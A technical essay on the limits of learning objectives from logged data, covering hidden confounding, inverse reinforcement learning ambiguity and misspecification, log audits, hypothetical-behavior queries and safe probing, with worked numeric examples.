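If the log omits severity, the learner has only the last row, where the drug seems to cut recovery from 70% to 50%. The data conditions don't detect this error. Each action makes up half of the log, so both eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are 0.5, and always treating and never treating each have a concentrability of 2. A million records in the same proportions would shrink the standard error of the difference to about 0.1 percentage points, but the estimated difference would still be wrong. Pessimism subtracts the same penalty from both actions, so it also leads to withholding the drug.

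Severity is an unmeasured confounder, which *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) defines as a variable that affects both action and reward but is missing from the data. The guarantees that Jiang and Xie describe assume that the behavior policy chose each action from the recorded state alone, but these doctors also used severity. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, call the assumption of no hidden confounding "fundamentally unverifiable". If the doctors had prescribed at random and the drug had actually lowered recovery from 70% to 50%, the log would look the same. According to *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026), more data of the same kind doesn't help, even when it comes from a competent policy that tries many actions.

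The Women's Health Initiative, for example, studied hormone replacement therapy in an observational study and a clinical trial run in parallel. Kallus and Zhou recount that the observational study suggested the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but the trial's hormone arm ended early because heart disease was dangerously more common in that group. One proposed explanation for the discrepancy is that women who chose the therapy also exercised more and ate better.

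### How far a hidden variable could move the answer

Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on the confounding and works out which answers remain possible. Let e be the share of patients with the same recorded features who received the logged action. Let e\* be the probability of that action once we also know how the patient would respond to it. Kallus and Zhou assume that

1/Γ ≤ [e\*/(1 − e\*)] / [e/(1 − e)] ≤ Γ

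where Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. Each outcome should count with weight 1/e\*, which must then lie between 1 + (1/e − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/e − 1). In the drug example e is 0.5, so the limits are 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ. To find the highest possible recovery rate under the drug, we give the larger weight to treated patients who recovered and the smaller weight to the rest.

| Γ | Recovery if everyone is treated | Recovery if nobody is treated | Effect of drug, in points |
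|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | −20 |
| 1.5 | 40–60% | 61–78% | −38 to −1 |
| 2.5 | 29–71% | 48–85% | −57 to +23 |

The true values are 65%, 55% and +10 percentage points. The true Γ is 2.5, because doctors treated 250 of the 350 patients whom the drug would fail to cure, so these patients' odds of treatment were 2.5 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. Above a Γ of about 1.53, the log no longer determines whether the drug helps.

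These ranges are wider than they need to be. Half of all patients received the drug, so the true weights of treated patients must average 2, but the weights used for the table may not. Requiring that average at Γ = 2.5 narrows the first range to 35–65%, the second to 49–79%, and the effect to between −44 and +16 percentage points. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) argues that the earlier method's bounds are not the tightest possible and offers tighter ones.

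When the effect is uncertain, a learner can still choose a policy with Kallus and Zhou's method, which picks the one with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as current practice. They prove that if Γ is large enough, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√n. In the drug example with Γ = 2.5, the method keeps the baseline, whether that is treating everyone or treating nobody. With Γ = 1.5 and a baseline of treating everyone, it withdraws the drug, which loses 10 recoveries per 100 patients.

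The choice of criterion can also change the decision. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for both worst-case welfare and worst-case improvement. At Γ = 2.5, maximizing worst-case welfare means withholding the drug, since 49% is better than 35%, while maximizing worst-case improvement means keeping the drug if everyone already receives it.

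Kallus and Zhou tested their method on the hormone data, using blood pressure plus an artificial benefit of treatment as the outcome. They learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 in the trial. When the added benefit was moderate, methods that ignored confounding did worse than treating nobody, and the robust method did better for some values of Γ. When treatment helped almost everyone, the robust method was too cautious and did worse than the standard method.

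Γ cannot be estimated from the log. One way to guide the choice is to drop each recorded variable in turn and see how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, dropping most variables changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, but dropping age changed them much more. Someone still has to judge whether an unrecorded variable could matter as much as age.

Hidden variables cause larger errors when they affect many decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes applications to sepsis care and a trial for autistic children. The bounds could still separate policies at a Γ above 5 when one decision was confounded, but they stopped being informative near 1.5 when every decision was. If two actions are equally common, each confounded decision multiplies the ratio between the largest and smallest possible weight by Γ, so ten decisions at Γ = 1.5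 give a ratio of about 58.

Some methods avoid choosing Γ. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound on the optimal value from known limits on the reward. In the drug example, the corresponding bounds come from assuming that every patient who received the other action would have recovered, or that none would. The effect then lies between −60 and +40 points, a valid range that doesn't determine the effect's sign. Proxies for the hidden variable can also give valid ranges under further assumptions, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

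### Preferences or mistakes?

Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar gap, since the log shows what an expert did but not how well the expert pursued their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns that reward into a policy. The learner observes only the policy. For a driver who always takes the road to the depot instead of the track to the cliff, all of these pairs fit:

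| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action | Depot 1, edge −1,000 |
| Takes the worst action | Depot −1, edge 1,000 |
| Takes the road whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 otherwise |

A cart that optimized the negated reward would drive off the cliff. When the model of the expert is correct, a second environment can remove structural ambiguity. It doesn't help here, because a driver who reliably does the worst thing under the negated reward behaves like the rational driver in every environment.

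Choosing the simplest explanation would favor the last two rows over a realistic account of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and reward. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the last two rows add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are close to this minimum. A realistic account would also have to specify the size of each bias, which makes it longer.

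The claim about realistic accounts is a conjecture, and program length depends on the programming language. The argument about the second row is stronger because negating both the planner and the reward barely lengthens the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a preference from its opposite.

Their remedy is to add normative assumptions about what counts as reasonable behavior, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about each other's motives, which suggests that they already share such assumptions. Even a weak assumption, like "drivers usually avoid what they dislike", rules out the second row, but it doesn't determine how often the driver makes mistakes or how large they are.

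### Preferences or beliefs?

A rational person can also mislead the learner by believing something the learner doesn't expect. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. Her call fits two opposite goals. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, from his confidence, that his hand is stronger. Inspecting how she reached the decision could show which goal she has, but only if we know what each step in her reasoning represents.

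A driver's false beliefs can also make a learner misjudge the size of a preference. Suppose the cart's driver takes the road, which earns 1, instead of the icy shortcut, which earns 2 if the cart arrives. If the driver thinks the chance of sliding to the edge is q, this choice implies that the reward at the edge is at most 2 − 1/q. A learner who uses the true chance of 1% infers a reward of −98 or less. But if the driver wrongly believes the chance is 50%, the reward could be as high as 0.

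Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and explain that researchers need one because choice data supply fewer numbers than there are unknown rewards and beliefs. When the rewards are known, researchers can instead infer beliefs from choices. Anderson and colleagues estimated what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that a player earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and by somewhat restricting the form of the beliefs.

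Comparison data can also mix a rater's goals with their beliefs, a problem that *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) addresses. A rater who sees only the first half of a trip may judge it partly by what they expect to happen next. If they see the whole trip, they don't have to guess.

### When the model of the expert is slightly wrong

Most methods assume a fixed model of the expert, which may be inaccurate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show which errors in that model are harmless. If the model assumes that the expert always acts optimally, no error is harmless. Under the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, many errors are harmless if the goal is only to find the best policy. The real expert only has to take every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If the goal is to rank all policies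 correctly, only the model's randomness parameter can be wrong.

No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even small errors in these can have large effects, though they had presumed otherwise in 2022. They measure the distance between two rewards, ignoring shaping terms and scale, from 0 if the rewards rank policies the same way to 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. The standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, unless actions have no effect on the next state.

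The environment with two states, where the expert stays or switches half the time, shows why. Suppose the expert's discount factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.89. For any function v, the learner accepts the reward

log π(a | s) + v(s) − 0.89 E[v(s′)]

Under the true discount factor, this reward equals log π(a | s) + 0.01 E[v(s′)] plus a shaping term that doesn't affect behavior. If v is 100 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, the learner has in effect added a bonus of 1 for every arrival in state 1. Under that reward, the expert should choose state 1 in 73% of decisions. If v is −100 in state 1 instead, the figure is 27%.

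The error is large only because v is large. If v can't exceed 1 in absolute value, the bonus is at most 0.01. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the rewards in this way or adding other kinds of data, but a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can produce large distances. With one state and two actions, changing the choice frequencies from 50.1% and 49.9% to 49.9% and 50.1% reverses the implied ranking of the actions, so the distance is 1. That distance overstates the practical harm, since the two actions' rewards differ by only 0.004 when the entropy weight is 1.

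### Precise weights that are wrong

Using measured rewards avoids having to model an expert, but the regression may lack a feature. Suppose the cart earns a delivery fee of 2 per unit of load, so its reward is 3 × speed − energy + 2 × load, but the log omits the load. On flat roads, energy use is 2 × speed + load.

| Speed | Energy | Load (unrecorded) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
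| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The fitted weights on speed and energy, (−1, 1), reproduce every score, but both have the wrong sign, since the true weights are (3, −1). This happens even though the Gram matrix has full rank, with a smallest eigenvalue of 0.54, and the standard error is at most 0.014 in any direction with 100 copies of each record and noise of 0.1 per score. The fitted weights predict well on flat roads, where energy use reveals the load. For an unloaded climb with regressor (1, 4), they predict a score of 3 instead of −1.

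An objective that changes during recording can have the same effect. Outdated records in a history stack pull the estimate toward the old weights, but a mix of old and new records can also fit weights that were never correct. Suppose the cart records (1, 2) and (2, 4) while the true weights are (3, −1). The price of energy then rises, which changes the true weights to (3, −2), and the cart records a climb at (1, 4). The scores are 1, 2 and −5, and only the weights (7, −3) fit all three.

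### Which failures leave traces

In the drug example, confounding can't be detected from the records, because they would look the same if the drug were harmful and prescribed at random. A missing feature or a changed weight does show up in the records if the same recorded situation occurs under different hidden conditions. If the log contained both a loaded trip and an unloaded climb at (1, 4), their scores would be 3 and −1, too far apart for noise of 0.1 to explain. A learner who didn't know the noise level might still attribute the difference to chance. Similarly, a flat trip at (1, 2) after the price rise would score −1 instead of 1, and the dates would suggest a change.

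A wrong model of the expert can be harder to detect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that human behavior differs measurably from data generated by the standard models. But with unrestricted rewards, the Boltzmann model fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. Restricting the rewards makes the model testable, though a failed test doesn't show whether the restriction or the model is wrong.

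A dated log shows when an expert's behavior changes, but it may not show why. A driver who starts taking the icy shortcut may now care more about arriving early, or may now believe the ice is safer.

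## How can a learner test its log and fill gaps without dangerous actions?

Before it acts, a learner can check its log for directions that the records never cover. It can then fill some of these gaps with calculations, questions or gentle experiments. A hidden confounder or a wrong model of the expert, however, may be undetectable from the log.

### Auditing a small log

For a linear reward with measured scores, an audit takes four steps:

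1. Compute the Gram matrix, its rank, its smallest eigenvalue and its condition number.
2. Find the eigenvector that belongs to the smallest eigenvalue. This is the weakest direction.
3. Write the intended decision as the difference d between the feature vectors of the two options, and check whether the log determines dᵀw.
4. If it does not, check whether any record that this environment could produce would help. If none would, the ambiguity is structural.

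For comparison data, the first step uses feature differences instead of features. For a value function, the matrix A from least-squares temporal-difference learning replaces the Gram matrix.

Suppose the cart's log contains speed, energy use and motor heat, and that heat always equals energy use on this cart.

| Speed | Energy | Heat | Score | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.07 |
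| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1.00 |

The Gram matrix has eigenvalues of 0, 0.16 and 179.8, so its rank is 2 and its condition number is infinite. The weakest direction is (0, 1, −1), because raising the energy weight and lowering the heat weight by the same amount changes no score. The log determines that the speed weight is 3 and that the energy and heat weights sum to −1, but it does not determine either of those two weights individually.

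Whether this matters depends on the decision. If d is orthogonal to the null space and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of dᵀw is 0.1 × √(dᵀG⁺d), where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Gram matrix.

| Decision | Difference d | Estimated gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive at speed 3 instead of 1 on the flat | (2, 4, 4) | 2 | 0.05 |
| Climb a steep hill instead of standing still | (1, 4, 4) | −1 | 0.22 |
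| Run a cooling fan at speed 2 | (0, 0.2, −1) | Undetermined | Infinite |

The log is good enough for the first two decisions. For the fan, the gain is −0.2 if only energy matters and +1 if only heat matters.

The fourth step is to run the rank test on everything the cart could do, including trips it has never made. Adding the steep climb would raise the middle eigenvalue from 0.16 to 0.74, but the zero eigenvalue would remain because heat equals energy on every road. The ambiguity about the fan is therefore structural, and no trip could resolve it.

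The leverage of a record x, xᵀG⁺x, measures how much the fit at that record depends on the record's own score. The fourth record has a leverage of 1, the maximum, because it is the only one off the line where energy is twice speed. This means we couldn't detect an error in its score from the other records. If someone had entered its score as 0 instead of 1, the speed weight would become 5 and the other two weights would add up to −2. All four scores would still fit perfectly, but the estimated gain from the steep climb would be −3 instead of −1.

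Because eigenvalues and condition numbers depend on the units of measurement, the standard error of a decision is the safer figure to act on.

### Why the best policy's coverage cannot be checked

A controller can check the rank condition on a history stack from its own records. Concentrability for an optimal policy is harder to check because it depends on which policy is optimal, and the learner may not be able to tell that from the log.

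Suppose γ = 0.9 and a log contains only slow trips by the delivery cart, with a full or low battery. The log is the same whether a fast trip would earn 1.8 or 3. If it earns 1.8, slow driving is optimal and has a concentrability of 1. If it earns 3, alternating between fast trips and recharging is worth 15.8, compared with 10 for slow driving, but this alternating policy has infinite concentrability because the log contains no fast trips.

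A learner can still estimate coverage for a particular candidate policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that trains a classifier to distinguish logged state-action pairs from pairs the candidate visits in a learned model. With equal numbers of each, a pair that the classifier assigns to the candidate with probability p has a density ratio of about w = p/(1 − p). The effective sample size is then

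ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

where the sums run over the logged records. Take the earlier log of 1,000 trips with 94% slow driving, 3% fast driving and 3% recharging. For the alternating policy, the ratios are 0, 17.5 and 15.8, and the effective sample size is about 60, which is the number of records that show anything this policy does.

The survey suggests going ahead only if the effective sample size is at least 200, the 99th percentile of the ratios is at most 30, and the 95th percentile of the leverage scores is at most 0.5. It calls these thresholds practical defaults and lists rigorous confidence intervals for such estimates as an open problem. The log of 1,000 trips fails the first test, but a log of 4,000 trips in the same proportions would pass all three.

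A bad log can also pass these tests. Suppose a log contains only slow driving, and the policy drives slowly half the time and spends the other half in situations the log never shows. Every record then has the same ratio, 0.5, so the effective sample size equals the size of the log, and the other two tests also pass. The average ratio reveals the problem because it should be about 1 but is only 0.5. Even this check relies on the learned model to predict how often the policy leaves the recorded region.

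The same survey proposes a test for the function class. The learner fits a value function backwards from the last step and measures its Bellman error on held-out records. Errors that grow toward the early steps suggest that Bellman completeness fails, and large errors everywhere suggest that realizability fails. But random outcomes can cause false alarms. If the next state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, the correct prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.5 every time.

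### Calculating at states nobody visited

Once a learner has a model of the dynamics, it can compute the Bellman error at any state without visiting it. *Concurrent learning-based approximate optimal regulation* (Kamalapurkar, Walters and Dixon, 2013) uses errors computed this way to replace the probing signal that online optimal control normally requires.

Suppose dx/dt = ax + u, the cost is x² + u², and the learner estimates the future cost as Wx². The corresponding input is u = −Wx, and the Bellman error is

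δ = x² (1 + 2aW − W²)

When the system rests at x = 0, the error is zero for every W, so the learner gets no information about W. At a simulated state x = 1, the only positive W that makes the error zero is a + √(a² + 1), which gives the correct value of 2.41 for a = 1.

The simulated state adds no information about a. If the learner's estimate of a is 0.5, it settles on W = 1.62, and the error is zero at every other simulated state too. Information about a has to come from real motion, so the method has two rank conditions. The stored data must span the unknown parameters of the dynamics, and the simulated points must span the weights of the value function. The learner can check the first condition from its records. The second depends on estimates that keep changing, so nobody can guarantee it beforehand. Kamalapurkar and colleagues recommend using many more points than weights.

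The method assumes that the unknown part of the dynamics is a linear combination of known functions, and that the cost function and the effect of the inputs are known. Under these assumptions, the state and the policy converge to within a bounded distance of their targets. If the model's form is wrong away from the recorded states, the errors calculated there are also wrong.

### Asking about hypothetical behavior

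A model can also generate scenes for a person to judge. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST that invents trajectories, asks a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and trains a set of reward models on the labels. In each round it looks for four kinds of trajectory:

- one on which the reward models disagree most;
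- one with the highest predicted reward, which may expose behavior that the models wrongly favor;
- one with the lowest predicted reward, which supplies examples of danger;
- one that differs most from the trajectories already labeled.

Each search maximizes J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J scores the trajectory τ on one of these criteria and p(τ) is its probability under the learned model. Lowering λ allows scenes that are more informative but less realistic.

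In a navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and was tested in the opposite corner, next to a trap. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state without visiting any during reward learning, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that used only queries about trajectories from the training environment recognized none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that realistic queries would miss the trap, which made a low λ, allowing less realistic queries, essential. In a car-racing game, where training and test conditions were alike, fully realistic queries worked best.

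These experiments used simulated users who always gave correct labels. The dynamics model came from random exploration, which may itself visit unsafe states. The paper suggests that safe expert demonstrations and records of past failures could replace this exploration.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated 3D arena while trying to avoid danger, and contractors then spent 10 hours drawing reward curves for generated video clips. The agent's task was to collect three apples without falling off the edge. The ReQueST agent collected two on average, while a standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three but fell more than 900 times in training, even in its best case. ReQueST reduced unsafe events by a factor of 3 to 20, and the remaining ones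 in training were all contractors' mistakes.

When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall, the agent was about as safe as before. The contractors had been told to give negative rewards near the edge, so the reward model did not need examples of falls. This works only where people can see danger approaching. The paper's counterexample is a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where safe turns to unsafe almost instantly. People must also be able to recognize the danger.

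The choice of question also affects the result. With simple labels instead of curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, partly because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten. The curves rewarded being close to an apple rather than eating it, so the researchers had to program a bonus for eating.

Because such answers give no new information about where actions lead, Pace and colleagues keep only policies that could be optimal under a pessimistic model of the transitions. They then ask about the two policies whose comparison is most uncertain.

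### Recording a second environment

A cart with a fan can separate energy from heat, which no question about the existing cart's trips can do. Suppose that at speed 2 the fan adds 0.2 to energy use and removes 1 from heat, which gives the regressor (2, 4.2, 3). One such record raises the rank to 3. The standard error for the fan decision is then 0.11, small enough to distinguish a gain of −0.2 from a gain of +1.

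Before recording anyone in a second environment, an engineer can use the rank tests of Rolland and colleagues to check whether that environment would help identify the objective. The tests apply to logs of expert actions without scores, and the engineer must know the transition probabilities and discount factors.

The new assumption is that the objective stays the same. Suppose that, apart from noise, only speed and energy matter, and that customers' dislike of the fan's noise lowers the score by 0.5 per trip. The record then scores 1.3 instead of 1.8. A learner that ignores noise would infer an energy weight of −1.42 and a heat weight of +0.42, and conclude that heat is desirable.

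### Small probes within known limits

If the missing records must come from the real system, the learner can try small changes around behavior known to be safe. In a linear model, n probes of size h along a weak direction reduce the standard error in that direction to about σ/(h√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each score. With σ = 0.1, one probe of size 1 gives a standard error of 0.1. Gentler probes of size 0.1 can reach the same precision, but the learner needs 100 of them.

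The limits also need justification. Rahtz and colleagues observe that most work on safe exploration assumes either that the unsafe states are known in advance or that the state space is reasonably smooth. Suppose a cart tips over when its stability margin reaches 0. If the margin is 5 at speed 3, and each extra unit of speed reduces it by at most 2, the cart can try speed 5 and keep a margin of at least 1. But the log may not establish the limit of 2, and a sudden change such as a patch of ice would violate it.

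Some gaps are also slow to fill. Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023), in *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that needs c(s, a) records of each chosen state-action pair. Their lower bound on the expected number of episodes is, apart from a factor for the allowed chance of failure,

min over ρ of max over (s, a) of c(s, a)/ρ(s, a)

where ρ(s, a) is the probability of visiting the pair in an episode, and the minimum covers all visiting patterns that a policy can produce. (The full bound treats each time step separately.) Suppose a learner needs 20 records from each of two places and can attempt only one per episode. If it always reaches the first but reaches the second on only 10% of attempts, it needs about 220 episodes. The bound holds even for a learner that already knows the transition probabilities.

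Al-Marjani and colleagues assume that some policy can reach every state, and they set no safety limit. If we allow only safe policies and none of them reaches a required state, ρ is zero there and the bound is infinite.

### When choosing the experiment helps little

Carefully designed inputs can reduce the amount of probing, but sometimes only slightly. Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, study linear systems when the engineer has a finite list of candidates that includes the true one. Their version of persistent excitation is weaker than the usual one, since the data only have to separate the true system from each rival:

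average of E‖ΔA x + ΔB u‖² > 0 over each block of time

where ΔA and ΔB are the differences between the true matrices and the rival's, and the norm is scaled by the noise. Parts of the system that are the same in every candidate need no excitation.

In one of the paper's examples, the only unknown is whether one entry of A is 0.1 or 0.2. With a single input, random signals are as good as the best design. If we add nine inputs that drive separate, known parts of the system, random signals waste 90% of their power on those parts. The following figures come from applying the paper's lower bounds to this case, for 95% confidence and a noise variance of 1.

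| Total input power | Steps needed with the best input | Steps needed with random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 4 | About 39 |
| 1 | About 212 | About 386 |

Design saves about 90% of the steps when inputs are strong, but less than half when they are gentle, which is usually safer, and noise provides much of the excitation.

In simulations, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues found that designing the experiment helped a lot when four candidate systems differed in only a few entries, but much less when they drew 20 alternatives at random around the true system. An audit that finds one weak direction is therefore a better reason to design an experiment than general uncertainty about the system. The method also assumes that the true system is among the candidates, and its theory limits average input power but not the states that the system may enter.

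### Using prior knowledge

Prior knowledge can also make an unrecorded danger or opportunity more or less plausible. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, build this into a coverage measure. For a possible model m of the environment, let f(m) be its mean squared error along the target policy's path in that model, and let g(m) be its mean squared error on the log. The robust measure is the largest f(m)/g(m) among all plausible models. Bayesian concentrability is

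C_Bayes = E[f(m)] / E[g(m)]

where E averages over the posterior, the probabilities of the models after seeing the log. It never exceeds the largest ratio among the models in the posterior.

Suppose one model has an error of 0.01 on the log and 0.02 along the policy's path, so its ratio is 2. Another fits the log perfectly but has an error of 0.5 along the path, so its ratio is infinite. The Bayesian figure is 2.5 if their posterior weights are 99% and 1%, and 52 if the weights are equal.

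The second model fits the log as well as the true one does, so the log has not ruled it out, even if the figure is low. The relative odds of these two models come entirely from the prior. More records of the same kind would count against the first model but not the second. If the weights shifted to 1% and 99%, the Bayesian figure would rise to about 5,000.

The guarantee also requires the posterior to include the true model, and the log to cover both the truly optimal policy and the policy the Bayesian learner chooses. The theorem comparing Bayesian with worst-case learning shows only that the Bayesian learner does better on some problems. In tests on 33 benchmark datasets, Ni and colleagues' algorithm performed about as well overall as leading conservative methods and set new records on seven.

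The Bayesian learner may also fill the gap by taking the untested action after deployment. In the paper's illustration, the log contains only one of two possible actions, and that action succeeds half the time. A learner with a large enough penalty for uncertainty never tries the other action. The Bayesian learner tries it briefly and loses a little if it is worse but gains a lot if it is better.

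That is a reasonable trade when a failed trial loses only one reward, but the same rule can lead a learner to accept a catastrophic risk. Suppose the known action earns 0.5 per step for 100 steps, for a total of 50. The other action has a 99% chance of earning 1 per step and a 1% chance of giving a reward of -1,000 on the first attempt, after which the learner returns to the known action. The expected total from trying it is about 89.5, so a learner that maximizes the average will take the 1% risk.
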